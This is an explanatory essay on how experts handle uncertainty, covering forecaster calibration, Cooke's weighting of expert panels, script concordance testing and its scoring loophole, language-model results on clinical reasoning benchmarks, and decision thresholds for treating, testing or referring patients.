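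Calibration also seems to improve with training. Tetlock's group later won a five-year forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community. Colson and Cooke (2017) recount in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that the group picked a few "superforecasters" from more than 3,000 people for their forecasting records. Forecasters in the tournament were overconfident by only about 3%, and training combined with teamwork reduced this to 1%.

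Experts can also be wrong together. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists about the future of AI, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress. The median doesn't show how sure each expert was, so this isn't evidence that individuals were overconfident. But it does show that it is risky to treat agreement among experts as a sign that they are right. If they all expect a trend to slow and it doesn't, most of their forecasts will be wrong in the same direction, and a second opinion from another of them won't help much.

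### When an intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for experiments on errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the fire commanders, spent several years trying to settle when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. They expected to disagree on many issues, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on most of the answer.

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon defined intuition as a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back information from memory, and that information supplies the answer. For such intuition to be reliable, the environment must be regular enough for the cues to be informative, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

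Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could spot babies who were developing dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though they could not at first explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found real warning signs, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A stock trader has just as much practice but much less to learn from, because any public information that predicted a share's price would already have changed it.

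A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but over time she can learn which choices improve her chances. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a feeling that a patient on his ward was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

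Kahneman and Klein rate medicine as fairly regular and long-range politics as close to unpredictable. The other ratings in the table are inferences from how each group works.

| Group and task | Is the environment regular? | Is feedback quick and clear? | Confidence compared with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters, rain and temperature | Yes | Yes | Close match |
| Doctors, possible pneumonia | Fairly | Sometimes | Too high |
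| Internists, hard written cases | Fairly | Often not | Far too high |
| Political experts, long-range events | Barely | No | Too high |
| Intelligence analysts, events within about a year | Partly | Not systematic | Somewhat too low |

The weather forecasters and political experts fit the theory well. The doctors fit it if they lack feedback. As Mandel and Barnes point out, a doctor whose patient recovers has little reason to question her forecast. If she treats a man for pneumonia and he gets better, she may never learn that he had only a bad cold.

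The analysts' results are harder to explain. They had no systematic feedback on their forecasts, and Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau that lists intelligence analysis among the professions in which experienced people perform poorly. The Canadian forecasts covered a year at most, which may matter because Kahneman and Klein accept that such professionals can get good feedback on short-term judgements. Critical managers may also have made up for some of the missing feedback.

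Kahneman and Klein argue that Tetlock's experts failed because long-range political forecasting is "simply impossible". If it were, the statistical models would have failed too, but Mandel and Barnes report that the models did much better than the best experts. At least some of the events Tetlock studied must have followed patterns that the experts missed or used inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein accept elsewhere that when cues are weak, a formula can beat a person because it applies them the same way every time. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, in which formulas were more accurate than clinicians in 63, about equal in 65 and less accurate in eight. But they infer that the political environment is unpredictable partly from the experts' failure to predict it, and if regularity is judged that way, their theory can explain any failure after the event.

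Meeting both conditions makes a person's judgements more accurate, but she may still not know which judgements are wrong. Professionals are often skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will succeed but have no skill at judging whether its shares are too cheap, and she can feel equally confident in both judgements. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He learned from the training school's figures that his unit's assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

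Kahneman and Klein explain this by how confidence arises. People feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is poor, so a few weak reports that repeat one another can be very convincing. People also can't tell from an intuition itself whether it is based on long experience or a crude rule of thumb. Experts are better at noticing when something in front of them does not fit, as the fire commander did when he saw smoke at the eaves. He was comparing the building with fires he knew, which is easier than inspecting the source of his own hunch. This suggests that asking experts to hand over cases with unfamiliar features would work better than asking them to hand over cases they feel unsure about. No study described here has compared the two.

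### Weighting experts by their answers

The surest way to learn how far to trust an expert's confidence is to test it. In the 1980s, Roger Cooke, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, developed the Classical Model, which does this for panels of experts. Organisations use it for questions they cannot answer from existing data, such as how ice sheets will behave or how dangerous a volcano has become.

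The experts answer about ten calibration questions from their own field, as well as the question of interest. They do not know the answers to the calibration questions, but the organisers do or soon will. One panel on food-borne illness estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200). For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that she thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value.

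Cooke's method gives each expert two scores. The accuracy score is the probability that someone whose ranges really had a 90% chance of being right would do at least as badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, so an expert can't do well just by giving very wide ones. The organisers multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, but give no weight to anyone whose accuracy score is below a cut-off.

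Suppose three engineers answer ten calibration questions, and the cut-off is 0.05.

| Engineer | True values outside her range | Accuracy score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 10 | 0.651 | 1 | 0.65 | 55% |
| B | 2 of 10 | 0.264 | 2 | 0.53 | 45% |
| C | 4 of 10 | 0.013 | 3 | 0.04 | 0% |

Engineer C's ranges are the narrowest, but someone with well-calibrated 90% ranges would miss four or more times in ten only about 1% of the time. The panel then estimates the chance that a dam will leak within ten years. A says 20%, B says 30% and C says 90%. The panel's answer is 47% with equal weights but about 24% with Cooke's weights, because C's weight is zero.

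The full method is stricter. It also checks whether the true values fall above and below the middle estimates about equally often, and sets the cut-off where the combined panel scores best. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding to carry out.

Experts vary widely on these tests. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested whether the differences were lasting or due to luck. They shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel and found that this almost never produced differences as large as the real ones. Some experts judge their own uncertainty much better than others, and a short test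 can help identify them.

Researchers disagree more about whether weighting experts accordingly improves the panel's answers. When Colson and Cooke scored panels on the same questions used to set the weights, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies. That test is too easy, because the weights had already been fitted to the answers. Ideally, researchers would check the panel's answer to the question of interest, but the true answer seldom becomes known, so they set the weights using some of the calibration questions and test the panel on the rest.

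Clemen, who first raised this objection, left out one question at a time and found that Cooke's weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but none when they enlarged the set to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time biases the test against Cooke's method. If one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another says 20%, and it lands heads five times and tails five times, both have done equally well. They get equal weight, and the panel says 50%. But if a researcher removes one tail to use as the test, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the panel gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. If the researcher removes a head instead, the panel gives that head only 32%.

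The bias is real, but the example also illustrates the critics' worry that weights based on a few answers can change a lot when one answer changes. Colson and Cooke themselves say that removing a single question can change an expert's accuracy score by a factor of three or more.

In their first review, Cooke and colleagues preferred to set the weights with 80% of the questions and test them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Cooke's weights won in 26 of the 33 studies. A second review extended the set to 49 studies, and the weights won in 42. If the two kinds of weights were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about twice in ten million tries. But with ten calibration questions, each test uses only two. Cooke also invented the method and co-wrote both reviews, and the winner is decided by the same score that sets the weights, which is accuracy multiplied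 by information.

On new questions, the weighted panels beat the equally weighted ones on that combined score because their ranges were narrower, even though their average accuracy score was lower (0.43 against 0.54). A narrower range is more useful to someone choosing between two vaccines, but an engineer deciding how high to build a flood wall may prefer a wider range that contains the true value more often.

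Some of the benefit comes simply from asking experts for ranges. On the salmonella question, the average of 48 experts' middle estimates was 533, far above the true figure of 200. When Cooke and colleagues combined the experts' full ranges and then took the middle of the result, they got close to 200, even with equal weights. Across 570 predictions, the errors from averaging middle estimates were 1.65 times as large as those from Cooke's weights and 1.46 times as large as those from equally weighted ranges. Cooke's weights therefore reduce error by about 39%, not the 65% that Cooke and colleagues report. Equally weighted ranges reduce it by about 32%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on scoring the experts.

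## How can an expert's handling of doubt be measured, and do machines match it?

Cooke's method scores an expert's answers but does not show how she reached them. To find out, researchers can ask her to go back over a real case. Gary Klein and his colleagues developed an interview for this purpose, the critical decision method, while working with fire commanders in the 1980s.

### Turning a memory into a record

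The interviewer asks for an incident in which the expert's own skill made a difference, and they go through it several times. The expert first tells the story without interruption. They then put the events on a timeline and mark each point where he made a decision or could have made a different one. For each point, the interviewer asks what he saw and heard, what he thought was happening, what he expected next, what else he considered doing and what he still didn't know. Finally, the interviewer changes the facts, asking for instance whether he would have done the same if there had been smoke at the front from the start, and asks what a newcomer would have got wrong.

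A record of the apartment fire in Klein's book might look like this.

| Moment | Cues | Explanation | Doubt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Front looks clear; laundry chute alight in the basement | The fire is still low in the building | None | Fight it from the first and second floors |
| Crew's report | Fire above the second floor; smoke from the eaves | The fire has climbed the chute and spread along the top floor | The first explanation no longer fits | Call a second unit and search for people |

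Researchers can compare many such records and look for cues that several experts used. This is how they identified the neonatal nurses' warning signs.

Like the accounts that officers and residents wrote, the record leaves out doubts the expert should have had but didn't, and it probably covers an incident he handled well. Knowing how the incident ended may make his early reasoning look tidier than it was. An interviewer who asks what else he considered may prompt him to invent an option. Each expert describes a different incident, so comparing their records can't show which of them handles doubt better.

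### Giving everyone the same doubt

To compare people, researchers need to give them the same case. In 2000, Bernard Charlin, a medical educator in Montreal, described a way to do this called the script concordance test. It is named after the "scripts" in which doctors are thought to store their knowledge of an illness, its signs and its treatment. A candidate reads a short case, a possible diagnosis and one new finding, then rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). Other questions ask about a test or treatment instead.

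Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, give the example of a 45-year-old man who has had chest pain and shortness of breath for five hours. The possible diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, and the new finding is a swollen right leg with dilated veins. A panel of experienced doctors answers the same question, and each answer's credit depends on how many of them chose it. Suppose ten experts answer as follows.

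| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who chose it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 1/7 = 0.14 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 7/7 = 1 |

The most popular answer earns one point, and every other answer earns a fraction of a point in proportion to its votes. A candidate who thinks the state of the leg makes an embolism somewhat more likely gets 0.29, and one who thinks it makes an embolism less likely gets zero. A candidate's final score is the average of her points over all the questions, as a percentage.

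If the ten experts took their own test, they would average 0.77 on this question, because three of them disagreed with the majority. A candidate who scores 77% may therefore be as good as the panel, so Charlin, Gagnon and colleagues argue in *Assessment in the Context of Uncertainty Using the Script Concordance Test* that raw scores can be interpreted only alongside the panel's average and spread.

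In *Script Concordance Tests*, Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008) recommend at least 15 experts for an important examination and about 20 cases with three questions each. They choose cases that even experts can't settle. They stress that an answer of 0 means the finding makes no difference, not that the candidate doesn't know. Recognising that a finding is irrelevant takes experience, and it matters because a doctor who reacts to every new fact will keep changing her mind.

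The test covers only one part of handling doubt. It supplies both the hypothesis and the finding, so it can't show whether a doctor would have thought of an embolism or looked at the man's leg. It also doesn't measure whether she would treat him, wait or call a colleague.

A good score might come from bad reasoning. To check, Wan and colleagues had 209 medical students write down their reasons. Of the 1,679 answers that earned full credit, 1,673 rested on sound reasoning, and nearly all the answers that earned no credit rested on faulty reasoning. But only one researcher judged the reasons, by comparing them with the panel's, and the team had already changed or dropped questions on which the panel was badly split. The result shows that students who agreed with the panel did so for the panel's reasons, but not that the panel was right.

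### Scoring well by never being sure

The scoring also has a loophole. In *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) reanalysed an earlier test and found that candidates could greatly raise their marks by never choosing the extreme answers, −2 and +2. Someone who answered 0 to every question would have beaten most of the people who took the test properly.

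Cautious answers score well because of how experts disagree. Suppose that on another question two experts choose −1, four choose 0, three choose +1 and one chooses +2. These answers earn credits of 0.5, 1, 0.75 and 0.25, so a candidate who knows nothing can score well by answering near the middle. Experts who disagree often choose neighbouring answers, and a middle answer has neighbours on both sides. Test writers also look for questions that divide the panel a little, and questions to which most experts answer −2 or +2 tend to be too clear-cut for that. A naturally bold candidate can therefore score lower than an equally knowledgeable but timid one.

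Lineberry and colleagues also object that the scoring key can be illogical. If seven experts choose +1 and three choose −1, a candidate who picks −1 gets 0.43 points and one who picks 0 gets none, even though 0 is closer to the majority's view. They conclude that nobody should recommend scoring the test this way.

Defenders of the test replied that the reanalysed data came from a panel of only eight. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) repeated the exercise on three tests with panels of 16 to 42. Answering 0 to every question scored between 52% and 53%, while real candidates averaged 59% to 68%. That is much less alarming than beating most candidates, but on the radiation oncology test it was still slightly better than the medical students, who answered honestly and averaged 51.6%. Lubarsky and colleagues accept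 that this is a serious problem, though they found no sign that anyone had used the trick.

They suggest dropping questions where the panel's favourite answer is 0. When they cut these from 24% of the oncology test to under 7%, the trick scored more than two standard deviations below the average, which would normally be a fail. They also cite See, Tan and Lim, who found that avoiding −2 and +2 no longer helped once one of those was the favourite answer to half the questions.

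Both repairs have drawbacks. Lubarsky and colleagues admit that dropping the zeros removes the questions that test whether a doctor can ignore an irrelevant finding. In *The script concordance test*, a commentary on their study, Custers (2018) adds that students would soon learn to avoid 0 instead. He also doubts that 0 is often strictly correct, because a finding unrelated to an embolism may make pneumonia more likely, which makes an embolism less likely if the patient has only one of the two.

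Another proposal is a three-point scale, which *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of examinations in German-speaking countries, attributes to Lineberry and colleagues. Lubarsky and colleagues prefer five points because random guessing scored closer to the real candidates' average on a three-point scale. But they seem to have compared the guesser's three-point score with the candidates' five-point scores. Real candidates would probably score higher on a three-point scale too, so this is weak evidence against it.

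### Language models take the test

McCoy and colleagues (2025, *NEJM AI*) turned the script concordance test into a benchmark for language models. They collected 750 questions from ten datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, covering several countries and specialties. For comparison, they had answers from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors training in a specialty) and 300 attending physicians (doctors who have finished their training).

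*Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, the PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, reports results for ten models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 58.2%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The models equalled or beat the students on several tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. They did much worse than they usually do on multiple-choice medical exams.

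The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, covered only four models. GPT-4o came first with 63.6%, ahead of o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. This suggested that such training might make a model worse at handling doubt, and PcMED Project repeats the suggestion. The published results make it harder to believe, because o3, also a reasoning model, came first.

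McCoy and colleagues traced many of the lost marks to overconfidence. The models chose −2 and +2 too often and failed to recognise when a finding should change nothing. This would be a bad habit in a doctor, but the scoring makes it look worse than it is, because a model that correctly judges that a finding favours an embolism but exaggerates by one step can lose most of the credit. Rescoring the answers on a three-point scale would help to show whether the models mostly exaggerate or misread the findings. If they mostly exaggerate, the gap between them and doctors would shrink.

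It would also help to know what a constant 0 would score on this benchmark. On Lubarsky's three tests, a constant 0 scored 52% to 53%, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored on this benchmark. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a score in the fifties may reflect very little skill.

All of these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their makers have since replaced them. We can't tell from these scores whether newer models still overreact to new findings.

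### Two studies of early diagnosis

In a study in *JAMA Network Open*, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including newer ones, on 29 published cases. They gave each model the patient's age, sex and symptoms first, and the examination and laboratory results later. According to the hospital group Mass General Brigham's account of the study, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the information. But every model failed more than 80% of the time when asked at the start of a case to list the diagnoses worth considering, which doctors call the differential diagnosis.

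*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* the same month, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers gave OpenAI's o1 the notes on 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department, as they stood at three stages. Just after a nurse had assessed the patient, o1's list of diagnoses contained the true one or one very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two attending physicians. After an emergency doctor had seen the patient, o1 scored 72% and the physicians 62% and 53%. At admission, o1 scored 82% and the physicians 79% and 70%. o1's advantage was largest when there was least information, and it was statistically significant only at the first two stages.

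The models can't explain the disagreement, because GPT-5, which was in Rao's study, is newer than o1. The studies differed in almost everything else.

| | Rao and colleagues | Brodeur and colleagues, emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 29 published cases | 76 patients, from their hospital notes |
| A good list | Is an appropriate set of possible diagnoses | Has the true diagnosis, or one very close, among at most five |
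| Graders | Medical students | Two attending physicians who did not know who wrote each list |
| Compared with | Other models | Two other attending physicians |

The definition of a good list probably matters most. If the man with the recent knee operation turns out to have an embolism, Brodeur's graders would give a high score to a model that listed embolism, pneumonia, asthma, anxiety and bronchitis, because the list includes the right answer. A grader who wanted an appropriate list could fail it for leaving out a heart attack, which the doctor would also need to rule out.

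Another of Brodeur's experiments supports this reading. On 18 teaching cases, the researchers measured what share of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared in the first list. The median for o1-preview was 92%, which was not significantly higher than for the doctors or the older GPT-4. The model's clear advantage in finding the true diagnosis did not extend to listing the dangerous ones.

The 80% failure rate also seems to come from strict marking. Rao and colleagues combine five skills into one score, which HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) defines as a normalised area. If each skill is a corner of a pentagon and the score is the pentagon's area as a share of the largest possible area, a model with 20% for differential diagnosis and perfect marks for everything else would score only 68%. GPT-5 and Grok 4 scored 78%, so the overall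 score must include credit for partly good lists that are counted as failures in the failure rate.

Rao's study also had no doctors to compare the models with, so it can't show that doctors would have done better under the same marking. Marc Succi, its corresponding author, nevertheless said that differential diagnosis belongs to an art of medicine that AI can't currently replicate. Meyer's internists got nearly all of their harder cases wrong, so a model's poor results on a difficult test don't by themselves show that it is worse than a doctor.

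Brodeur's comparison also has weaknesses. The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) reports that the team chose patients whom the hospital had admitted, and that the two doctors were specialists in internal medicine, not emergency doctors. The sample therefore leaves out patients who were well enough to go home, for whom a doctor has to decide that a worrying symptom means nothing. The first set of notes also included the triage nurse's presumptive diagnosis, so a person had already done some of the thinking. Both the doctors and the model worked from text, whereas a doctor at the bedside can see how distressed a patient is and ask another question.

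The emergency cases were still the fairest test in the study. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* objects that the other five experiments took doctors' results from earlier publications, which used different graders. This weakens the study's most striking result, a median score of 89% for o1-preview on decisions about treatment and care, compared with 34% for doctors using ordinary reference materials. The paper also objects that the cases were different, but for this result the model and the doctors answered the same five cases.

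Brodeur and colleagues also tested two skills closer to handling doubt. They asked o1-preview to estimate the probability of a disease before and after a test result in five cases that 553 clinicians had already answered. It did about as well as GPT-4, and the clinicians' estimates varied much more than either model's. The researchers then asked it which test to order next in 136 difficult published cases. Two physicians judged that it chose the right test in 87.5% of them and an unhelpful one in 1.5%. But the prompt told the model to order tests, so it never had to decide whether it already knew enough to stop.

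The two studies are compatible because a model can name the true diagnosis early more often than two good doctors can and still write lists that a strict grader would reject. Neither study measured how confident the models were in their lists, so we can't tell from them whether the models were less confident in their worse lists.

### What counts as correct when experts disagree?

Brodeur's team could check each list against a final diagnosis that two doctors had worked out from the patient's whole record, including later visits. Even so, the graders agreed on the score for only 54% of the lists. Many tests have no later outcome to check against and use the majority view of a panel as the truth. Custers objects that a majority can be wrong and that panel members never have to defend their answers.

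Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, show that such tests can also hide the difference between an expert and a novice. Suppose that in each of 100 cases, three out of five doctors see a disease on an X-ray and two do not. Another equally good doctor has about a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority on each case, so she should expect to score about 60%. Her chance of scoring 80% or more is less than 2 in 100,000. Someone tossing a coin should expect to score 50%, not far below her. If nine out of ten doctors agree on each case, she has a 99% chance of scoring at least 80%, while the coin tosser should still expect about 50%.

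Elangovan and colleagues tested this on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had decided what each X-ray showed, and three others had read the same images for comparison. The table gives the results for spotting medical devices in the chest.

| Radiologists on the panel who agreed | X-rays | Accuracy of Gemini 3 | Accuracy of the other radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 62% | 67% |
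| 4 of 5 | 105 | 77% | 90% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 72% | 98% |

The model looks almost as good as a radiologist on the X-rays that divided the panel, but far worse on those that everyone found easy. If the test had included only the X-rays that divided the panel, its makers might have announced that the model nearly matched the experts.

Another of their examples has weaker support. For enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 and the radiologists had nearly the same overall F1 score, which combines the share of real cases a reader catches with the share of the reader's positive diagnoses that are correct. On the 162 X-rays where the panel was unanimous, the model's score was half the radiologists' (0.35 against 0.70). But only about six of those X-rays showed an enlarged heart, so a few images could have produced the gap. The model was only seven points behind in plain accuracy.

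Elangovan and colleagues advise researchers to collect several expert opinions on each case and report results separately by level of agreement. They place the most trust in cases with high agreement. Designers of the script concordance test prefer some disagreement. Fournier and colleagues report that questions on which the panel's answers vary better distinguish experienced candidates from inexperienced ones, although very wide disagreement is noise. Both views can be right, because a five-point scale with partial credit records how opinions vary, while a yes-or-no label records only the most common answer.

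Neither approach fully settles how to test whether someone's confidence is appropriate. Elangovan and colleagues argue that changing the measure does not help when experts are split. Judging by the Brier score, they seem to be only partly right. In a hypothetical example, three readers each state the probability that the next radiologist will see a disease on an X-ray. On some X-rays 60% of radiologists see it, and on others 95% do. The table shows each reader's expected Brier score, where lower is better.

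| Reader | X-rays that split radiologists 60–40 | X-rays that split them 95–5 |
|---|---|---|
| States the true percentage each time | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Always says 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always says 95% | 0.36 | 0.05 |

The divisive X-rays barely distinguish the skilled reader from the one who never commits himself, as Elangovan and colleagues would predict. But they do distinguish the skilled reader from the one who is always sure, which the easy X-rays can't do. McCoy's models, which tend to answer −2 or +2, resemble the reader who always says 95%. A test made up only of clear-cut positive cases would not have revealed this tendency.

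## When is it right to act, look further or hand over?

A doctor with well-calibrated probabilities still has to decide what to do with them. If she estimates a 10% chance that the breathless man has a clot, should she give him a drug that could make him bleed?

It depends on what the drug does to people with and without a clot. Let p be the probability of a clot, B the drug's net benefit to a patient who has one, and H its harm to a patient who does not. She has to measure both in the same unit, such as percentage points of the chance of dying. Giving the drug then changes the expected result by

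pB − (1 − p)H

which is positive whenever

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If harm and benefit are equal, she should treat when a clot is more likely than not. If the benefit is nine times the harm, any probability above 10% is enough.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2012), in *Dual processing model of medical decision-making*, give figures for this decision. About 25% of patients with an untreated embolism die, and heparin, an anticoagulant, cuts this to between 2.5% and 7.5%, a benefit of 17.5 to 22.5 percentage points. They put the harm from life-threatening bleeding at 5 points in the worst case and print 0.037 for a typical patient, but their threshold fits only if they meant 0.37. The threshold then ranges from 1.6% for a patient who is unlikely to bleed to 22.2% for one at high risk.

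The breathless man had an operation three weeks ago, so his risk of bleeding is probably above average. Suppose the drug would cut his chance of dying by 20 points if he has a clot and raise it by 2 points if he does not. The threshold for treating him is then 2/22, or 9.1%, and his 10% chance of a clot is just above it. If the doctor treated a thousand men like him, she would save 20 of the 100 who had clots and kill 18 of the 900 who did not.

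The margin is so small that his preferences could change the decision. If he thought a fatal bleed was twice as bad as a fatal clot, the threshold would rise to 4/24, or 16.7%, and she should withhold the drug. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) points out that the original model did not explicitly account for such values.

### Why doctors want more certainty than the formula does

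In 2012, according to Djulbegovic and colleagues, most experts recommended anticoagulants only when the probability of an embolism exceeded 95%. Even with their least favourable figures, that makes sense only if a death caused by the drug is more than 60 times as bad as a death from an untreated clot. (NICE's later advice to treat a likely embolism while the patient waits for a scan implies a much lower threshold, at least for a few hours of treatment.)

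Doctors who treat tuberculosis show a similar gap. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, found that the calculated threshold for treatment is around a 2% to 3% probability of TB, while most physicians say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. In one study they review, 28 health professionals in Rwanda named a threshold of 52.5%. Yet when the researchers put the professionals' own estimates of the harms into the formula, they got 2.8%, almost the same as the 2.7% from published figures. The professionals knew roughly how dangerous the disease and the treatment were, but they weighed them differently from the formula.

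Regret may explain part of this. A doctor may feel worse about killing a healthy patient with an unnecessary drug than about letting a sick patient die untreated. Including regret and cost raised the calculated threshold in Rwanda to 11.9%, still far below 52.5%. Djulbegovic and colleagues offer a formula that combines calculation with intuition. Using numbers chosen for illustration, they show that a doctor who gives intuition 77% of the weight and feels that the harms outweigh the benefits could reach a threshold of 96.6%. They had not yet compared the model with real decisions.

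They also argue that doctors who obeyed the calculated thresholds would treat far too many people, because most approved treatments do much more good than harm. If the extra treatment would waste money or cause side effects that nobody counted, it is better to add the waste and side effects to H than to correct for them by feel. A doctor who corrects by feel may overshoot, as the 95% rule seems to.

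Some of the caution is sensible, because the formula assumes that the doctor must treat now or never. In a South African study that de Rooij and colleagues describe, doctors read hypothetical cases of patients with HIV and chose whether to test, treat or do neither. Their choices implied a threshold of 79.6% for a stable hospital patient and 3.4% for an unstable one. The illness is more dangerous to the unstable patient, and the doctor has less time to investigate.

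### When a test is worth doing

*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) added a test to the choice. The doctor can then withhold the drug, give it at once, or test first and treat only if the result is positive. The test's sensitivity, Se, is the share of patients with a clot who test positive, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of patients without a clot who test negative.

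Compared with withholding the drug from everyone, testing helps the patients whose clots it finds and harms those who get a false alarm. The gain and the loss balance when p × Se × B = (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H, which gives the

testing threshold = (1 − Sp)H / [(1 − Sp)H + Se × B]

Compared with giving everyone the drug, testing spares most of the patients who have no clot but misses some who do. These balance when (1 − p) × Sp × H = p × (1 − Se) × B, which gives the

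test-treatment threshold = Sp × H / [Sp × H + (1 − Se)B]

Below the testing threshold, the doctor should withhold the drug without testing, and above the test-treatment threshold she should give it without testing. Suppose, for example, that the lung scan finds 90% of clots and gives a false alarm in 5% of patients without one. With a harm of 2 and a benefit of 20, scanning is the best choice when the probability of a clot is between about 0.6% and 49%. The table shows what the scan would do for patients inside and outside that range.

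| Probability before the scan | After a positive scan | After a negative scan | Decision (threshold 9.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 5% | 0.03% | No drug, whatever the scan shows |
| 10% | 67% | 1.2% | Drug only if the scan is positive |
| 60% | 96% | 14% | Drug, whatever the scan shows |

The scan changes what the doctor believes about all three patients, but it can change what she does only for the second, so the value of information is zero for the other two.

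Among a thousand patients with a 10% chance of a clot, treating everyone saves a net 2 lives and scanning first saves 17.1, so the scan saves about 15 more. Among a thousand patients with a 60% chance, treating everyone saves 112. Scanning them and withholding the drug after a negative result would save fewer than 108, because the scan misses one clot in ten. The doctor should therefore treat a patient at 60% even if the scan is negative, so she has no reason to order it for this decision. The scan might still help her decide something else, such as whether to look for a different cause of the patient's symptoms.

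*Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* makes the same comparison for patients with HIV in Uganda. If Xpert, a rapid test for tuberculosis, came back negative, the doctor would withhold treatment from one patient but should still treat another because he is so likely to have the disease.

The calculation so far assumes that the scan does no harm. If it killed one patient in a thousand, through delay or side effects, the range in which it was worth doing would shrink to between 1.1% and 46%. De Rooij and colleagues note that this matters most for patients just above the testing threshold, who may be better off being watched for a while. The range also depends on how ill the patient is. In the South African study, it ran from 8.2% to 97% for the stable hospital patient and from 0.08% to 23% for the unstable one. Doctors should therefore treat the unstable patient on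 a moderate suspicion, even if they would wait for proof before treating the stable one.

The formulas treat a test result as positive or negative, but many tests give a number. A doctor can set a lower D-dimer cutoff for a man she already suspects of having a clot. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that ignoring this choice of cutoff biases the formulas toward too little testing.

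The same trade-off applies to handing a patient over. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* uses the term "decision threshold" because the decision may be to refer the patient to a higher level of care. A second opinion works like a test, and a doctor who would give the drug whatever the specialist said has no reason to delay treatment by asking. Whether the answer could change the decision also separates many of the sensible questions in earlier sections from some of the pointless ones. The police commander who kept requesting information about the hostage takers, for example, could have asked himself which answer would change his plan.

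### When the probability itself is in doubt

Now suppose the scanner is broken and the doctor has no single probability to compare with the threshold. The man resembles the patients in two studies, but one suggests a 2% chance of a clot and the other 14%, which puts them on either side of the 9.1% threshold. The table shows how many of a thousand such men would die, assuming that a clot kills 25% of the men who have one if they go untreated and 5% if they get the drug.

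| | If 2% have a clot | If 8% do (the average) | If 14% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug | 20.6 | 22.4 | 24.2 |
| Withhold it | 5.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |

If the doctor averages the two studies' estimates, she gets 8% and withholds the drug. Under Savage's theory, she should do this if she finds the studies equally credible, no matter how far apart their estimates are.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a different rule in 1989. The decision maker works out each option's expected result under the least favourable probability in the range, then picks the option whose worst result is best. Both options are worst at 14%, where the expected number of deaths is 24.2 with the drug and 35 without it, so the doctor gives the drug. She doesn't have to choose which worst case to dwell on, because the rule has her consider the worst case of each option. The rule also fits the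 choices people usually make with Ellsberg's urn.

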